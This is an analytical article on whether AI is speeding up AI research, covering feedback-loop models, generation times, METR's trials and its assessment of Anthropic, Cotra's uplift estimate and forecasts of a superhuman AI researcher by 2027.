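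Some areas also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Code speedups are easy to check, so AI will probably help most in the areas where the least improvement is left.

In one experiment, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Based on contributors' accounts, each 1% gain had cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence. If AI research as a whole works the same way, though, spending more on agents will soon stop helping.

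Another reason is that many of the best ideas only work well in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods need ever larger training runs to be useful, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips will eventually stop making progress. However, developers may have found methods for large models simply because they kept building larger ones. AI researchers who were short of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

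Data could be a limit too. Some researchers attribute most of what looks like algorithmic progress to better data. AI can already help design tasks for reinforcement learning, but it can't easily produce, say, records of how thousands of real construction projects turned out.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop that could still bring rapid improvement before AGI. It runs entirely on narrow abilities, such as making algorithms faster. Broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, benefit from the better software but play no part in producing it. AI research can therefore accelerate while the AI stays poor at many ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board.

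The loop may also get stronger if better AI earns companies more money, which they can spend on more chips. This effect is slower, because companies must first build data centres, and people may object. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Naam's estimate and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) uses the economists' model to argue that an intelligence explosion is far off. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep progressing far faster than almost any other technology, but not to explode.

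Naam puts the current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 in the model's terms. With a return to research of 1 and the 6.5 slope, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast over those 16 points. This is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported but overlaps with METR's survey, in which technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's estimate is therefore a reasonable reading of the same evidence for someone who distrusts the Anthropic figure.

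He also argues that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep progress steady, so they may need better AI just to maintain the present pace once those resources grow more slowly. He sees no sign so far of runaway progress, and thinks impressive results from AI research agents hide sharply diminishing returns.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, said he was agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the question matters much in practice, since AI is improving so quickly anyway. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questioned whether AI safety discussions should centre on an intelligence explosion.

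In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam's. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks this would produce so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of his evidence is METR's measurement of how much AI has already sped up Anthropic.

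Naam and Patel are partly talking about different stages. The economists' figures are for a loop in which people still do much of the work and limit its speed. As AI takes over the remaining tasks, each gain in capability should add more to research than the last. Cunningham and colleagues make this point, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A weak loop in 2026 is therefore good evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people are no longer needed. Naam's doubts about later stages have to rest on how fast ideas get harder to find.

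### The time it takes to go around

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery made the AI better immediately. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and his main result is that it determines how explosive the growth can be.

Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every three months. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second is four times as capable as the first, the third is eight times as capable as the second, and so on. After one year the AI is about 1,000 times as capable as at the start, and after two years about 69 billion times. Capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at any given time, because a finite number of generations can only produce a finite gain.

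Now suppose that each generation is only twice as capable as the last, but takes 20% less time. The first takes three months, the second 2.4, and the third 1.92. Infinitely many generations would take 3 / (1 − 0.8), or 15 months, so capability would grow without limit as that date approached. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or singularity.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this model if and only if capability grows without bound and the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, where *T*ₙ is the time taken by generation *n*. The sum can be infinite even if generation times approach zero. This happens if generation *n* takes 1/*n* years, so there is no singularity, however much each generation adds. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, there is a singularity even when each generation adds less than the last, for example when generation *n* adds 1/*n*.

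In the standard equation, growth faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. If *λ* exceeds *β* by any amount, the solution reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that even some continuous equations avoid this. If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. With separate generations, growth of this kind is the normal case.

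Generation times are unlikely to fall near zero. Ord notes that rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

Eth and Davidson considered this obstacle and thought it would delay an explosion without preventing it. If AI researchers made training 30 times more efficient, the company could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Their argument is reasonable for the first few generations, but some steps, such as long experiments, will probably stop getting shorter at some point.

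Ord finds it plausible that growth would then pass through several phases. It would start as an exponential at human speed and accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off. Even without further acceleration, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year if each generation took a month and doubled it. A tenfold speed-up alone, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human research into each year.

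His result also affects how to interpret signs of acceleration. Suppose an AI measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, this pattern would suggest that a singularity was coming. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

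Some measures could reach infinity without AI improving much. An AI that never made a mistake on METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or do anything the tasks didn't cover. Ord therefore warns against using time horizons to detect an explosion.

More generally, he argues that measurements over a short period can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens much further along the curve. Such measurements can still count as evidence. He would also track how the strength of the feedback changes and how far generation times fall, and he suggests requiring the leading companies to report those times.

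### The number that matters most

Whitfill and Cunningham consider the link between AI capability and the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. While people still do some of the research, much of that uncertainty is about how much a better model adds to research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency automatically doubles the number of AI researchers. If it also halves the compute each experiment needs, research effort doubles too, and the strength of the loop is *λ*/*β*.

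Whether full automation would lead to lasting acceleration therefore depends most on that ratio. The economists' main assumption puts it at exactly 1, which is the threshold. Their higher figure for software progress would make it about 2.1. Eth and Davidson's range with chips fixed is 0.5 to 2. The best available estimates therefore differ by a factor of about four and fall on both sides of the threshold. If near-frontier experiments are essential and software can't make them cheaper, there would be no lasting acceleration even at the top of that range.

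AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about whether self-improvement would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Using extra AI agents in place of extra staff would make such a trial much cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

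## How much AI already speeds up AI research

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance with 16 experienced open-source developers, who were independent programmers rather than an AI company's researchers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to an update by METR (2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

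The slowdown result is now out of date because it involved models from early 2025. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own gains.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

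METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, describes a pilot in November 2026 that worked around this problem. Everyone used AI and had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. METR assigned some people Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. This design can measure how much more one model helps than another, but not how much AI helps in total.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about speed and value. A worker might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may have little value. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) thinks even the value estimates may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest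 gains of any group.

### Anthropic's own figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share doesn't show how much faster the work went, because people still set the goals and reviewed the results.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code without considering their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it among the jobs that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it didn't save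 anyone four years of work.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a negative one.

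Even if all 130 people judged their own work correctly, Anthropic as a whole might have sped up much less than they did, since extra experiments may have to wait for chips.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

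This speedup is superhuman, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The result depends on how slow the starting code is, and engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for the company's largest training runs. The test also has a fixed goal and a timer to check the answer, which makes this kind of work one of the easiest parts of AI research to automate.

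### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research gets when people produce eight times as much code. In the simplest version of the calculation by Kwa (2026), labour uplift *U* depends on the increase in code *M* and the share of time *β* that researchers used to spend on coding:

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8, assuming AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

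The uplift hardly changes if coding can replace other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. If coding is a poor replacement, researchers would use the time AI saves to do other things, and coding would fall to 17% of their day. AI would then have to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to get eight times as much code, and the uplift would be 2.75. If coding is a good replacement, researchers would spend 83% of their day on it. AI would only have to make each hour 4.8 times as productive to get the same amount of code, and the uplift would be 2.91.

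The quality of the code makes more difference. In METR's 2025 trial, developers seemed to write about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

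Research also needs compute, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the labour uplift. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling research speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In findings published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen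 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some important uncertainties because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. An index like this has no natural unit, so the size of recent gains depends on how hard the newest tests are compared with the older ones. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about test difficulty and other choices in the analysis. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

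When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would presumably make the other companies' scores a worse guide.

This seems to conflict with the public index, which showed little sign of acceleration between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Unreleased models explain part of the difference. The internal models Anthropic has released to staff since Mythos Preview make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, at that model, and then returned to its old pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue this. METR dated each internal model by when most of Anthropic's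 employees got access to it, but it had only the scores and did not try the models itself.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

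Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted by adding emoji to a message, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

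New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their effect. They explain the earlier acceleration better than they explain a further doubling after October 2025.

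AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", and METR thinks such contributions could come soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

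Published test scores support the 1.9 figure, but the 80% figure depends mostly on METR's judgment. That judgment deserves some weight because METR had better information than anyone else outside the company. Still, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the July 2026 version's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automating research caused the doubling, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

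In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of its research due to AI. Its public risk report in August said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

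*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

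In early November, Anthropic said in a filing required to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

The wording of the policy partly supports her, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained rate, while METR used the rate over 19 months, and Anthropic may have been relatively slow for part of that time. If its best sustained rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured mainly well-specified tasks. The estimate could reasonably be 1.3 or 3, so it doesn't show whether the company has passed 2, though it makes Anthropic's confident "not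 yet" in August look unjustified.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She estimates a factor of about ten by adding one assumption at a time.

She starts by assuming that capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Their growth rates therefore add up. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let *g*_C be the growth rate of training compute and *g*_S the old growth rate of software efficiency. To double overall progress, software has to improve faster by a factor of

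2 + *g*_C/*g*_S

That factor is 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the acceleration was and how much of it AI caused.

Her next assumption is that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in software research. If the supply of compute grows no faster than before, making research *s* times as fast takes an uplift of *s*². That means an uplift of between 4 and 9. The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour:

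| Weight on labour | Uplift needed to make software research twice as fast | Uplift needed to make it three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 27 |
| One half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt, used by Kwa) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If it can't, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, even an infinite uplift might not triple the speed of software research. METR's finding would then need another explanation, such as better use of the compute for experiments.

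Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas have become harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months they would need an uplift of about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. An increase of only about 30% in the effort behind each improvement is enough to raise the required uplift from 6, near the middle of her range, to 10, because that increase is squared too.

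Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but this is weaker support than it seems. The polls asked people about their own work, and in METR's survey people reported larger gains in speed than in value. Her calculation could also easily have given 5 or 20.

She compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

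Cotra's assumptions also allow for a slower outcome. Under them, a tenfold increase in labour raises total research effort only about 3.2-fold, because compute for experiments hasn't increased. Over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, that gives their self-improvement loop a strength of about 0.5. With their higher figure for software progress, the strength is just under 1, the level at which the loop would sustain itself. Both results are well above Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, so if Cotra is even roughly right, the loop is much stronger than he thought, but it still may not be strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips.

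### The new forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. A twofold acceleration would imply a similar figure if AI supplied 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The 1.7 estimate would put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

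Hardly anyone at the project had expected this. Less than three months earlier, its model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would remove a company's need for human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would amount to AGI, so on this forecast any period of automated research before AGI could be very short.

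They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that reach a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

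The agreement between the five forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The earliest date for the superhuman researcher also moves later when the forecasters add the condition that runs must match their estimate of AI's contribution in May, which was 1.2-fold.

The 4% figure may also mean that the model or the measurement was wrong. Someone who thought such an acceleration had a 4% chance, and considered METR's findings ten times as likely if it had happened as if it hadn't, should now give it a probability of about 29%. The last method in the table treats the acceleration as certain, because it keeps only the runs that match the estimate. Lifland and colleagues can answer that the 4% came from a model they already knew to be imperfect, and that they had other evidence. They published quickly because they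 thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

### Objections to the assessment

Exaggeration by Anthropic, the only company METR studied, does not explain METR's result very well. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for rapid progress would help attract investors. But it has publicly described a smaller acceleration than METR found, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Commercial interest better explains the redactions, which keep useful information from competitors and the public.

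METR was not completely independent either. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

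The restriction to well-specified tasks is probably more serious. A program or another model can grade such tasks, so companies can train on them directly. If Anthropic got much better at this kind of training after October 2025, the index could rise twice as fast without a similar gain in models' ability to plan a research programme or manage people. Models have also come close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

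This objection weakens the evidence that AI is improving across the board, but it still allows for rapid progress before AGI. A company whose AI improves twice as fast at programming and other well-defined work, while staying weak elsewhere, is an example of such progress.

There is much less public evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and that this made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Both are examples of AI improving AI, but neither shows how much AI speeds up research across the whole company.

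Senior people at these companies expect a larger speedup. In a statement reproduced by Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and ask the US government to support international work on ways to control its pace. This is good evidence of what insiders believe, but not of how much AI has already sped up their research.

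### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI makes research much faster, public records should show discoveries arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used records up to August 2026 to look for changes in the rate of discovery in three fields.

The clearest change was in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 39 security flaws by 5 August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Firefox's developers disclosed 342 by early August, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly, though it may rise later because attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

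Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month to the main public archive roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but discoveries may not have increased as much. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. METR's count ended before OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

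METR found no clear acceleration in work on making algorithms more efficient, the field closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running efforts, including the competition to train NanoGPT quickly, where AI had contributed five improvements that made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and its contributors credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

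METR called this a puzzle because AI had done well when researchers tried it on individual optimisation problems. One possible reason is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, while few people would pay as much to improve Stockfish. Some of these problems may also have little room left for improvement.

AI companies could also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing advanced language models, so outsiders can't use it for this work as freely as the company's own researchers can. The flat public record is therefore only weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic. It is stronger evidence that the models publicly available by August 2026 had not yet sped up this kind of research in general.
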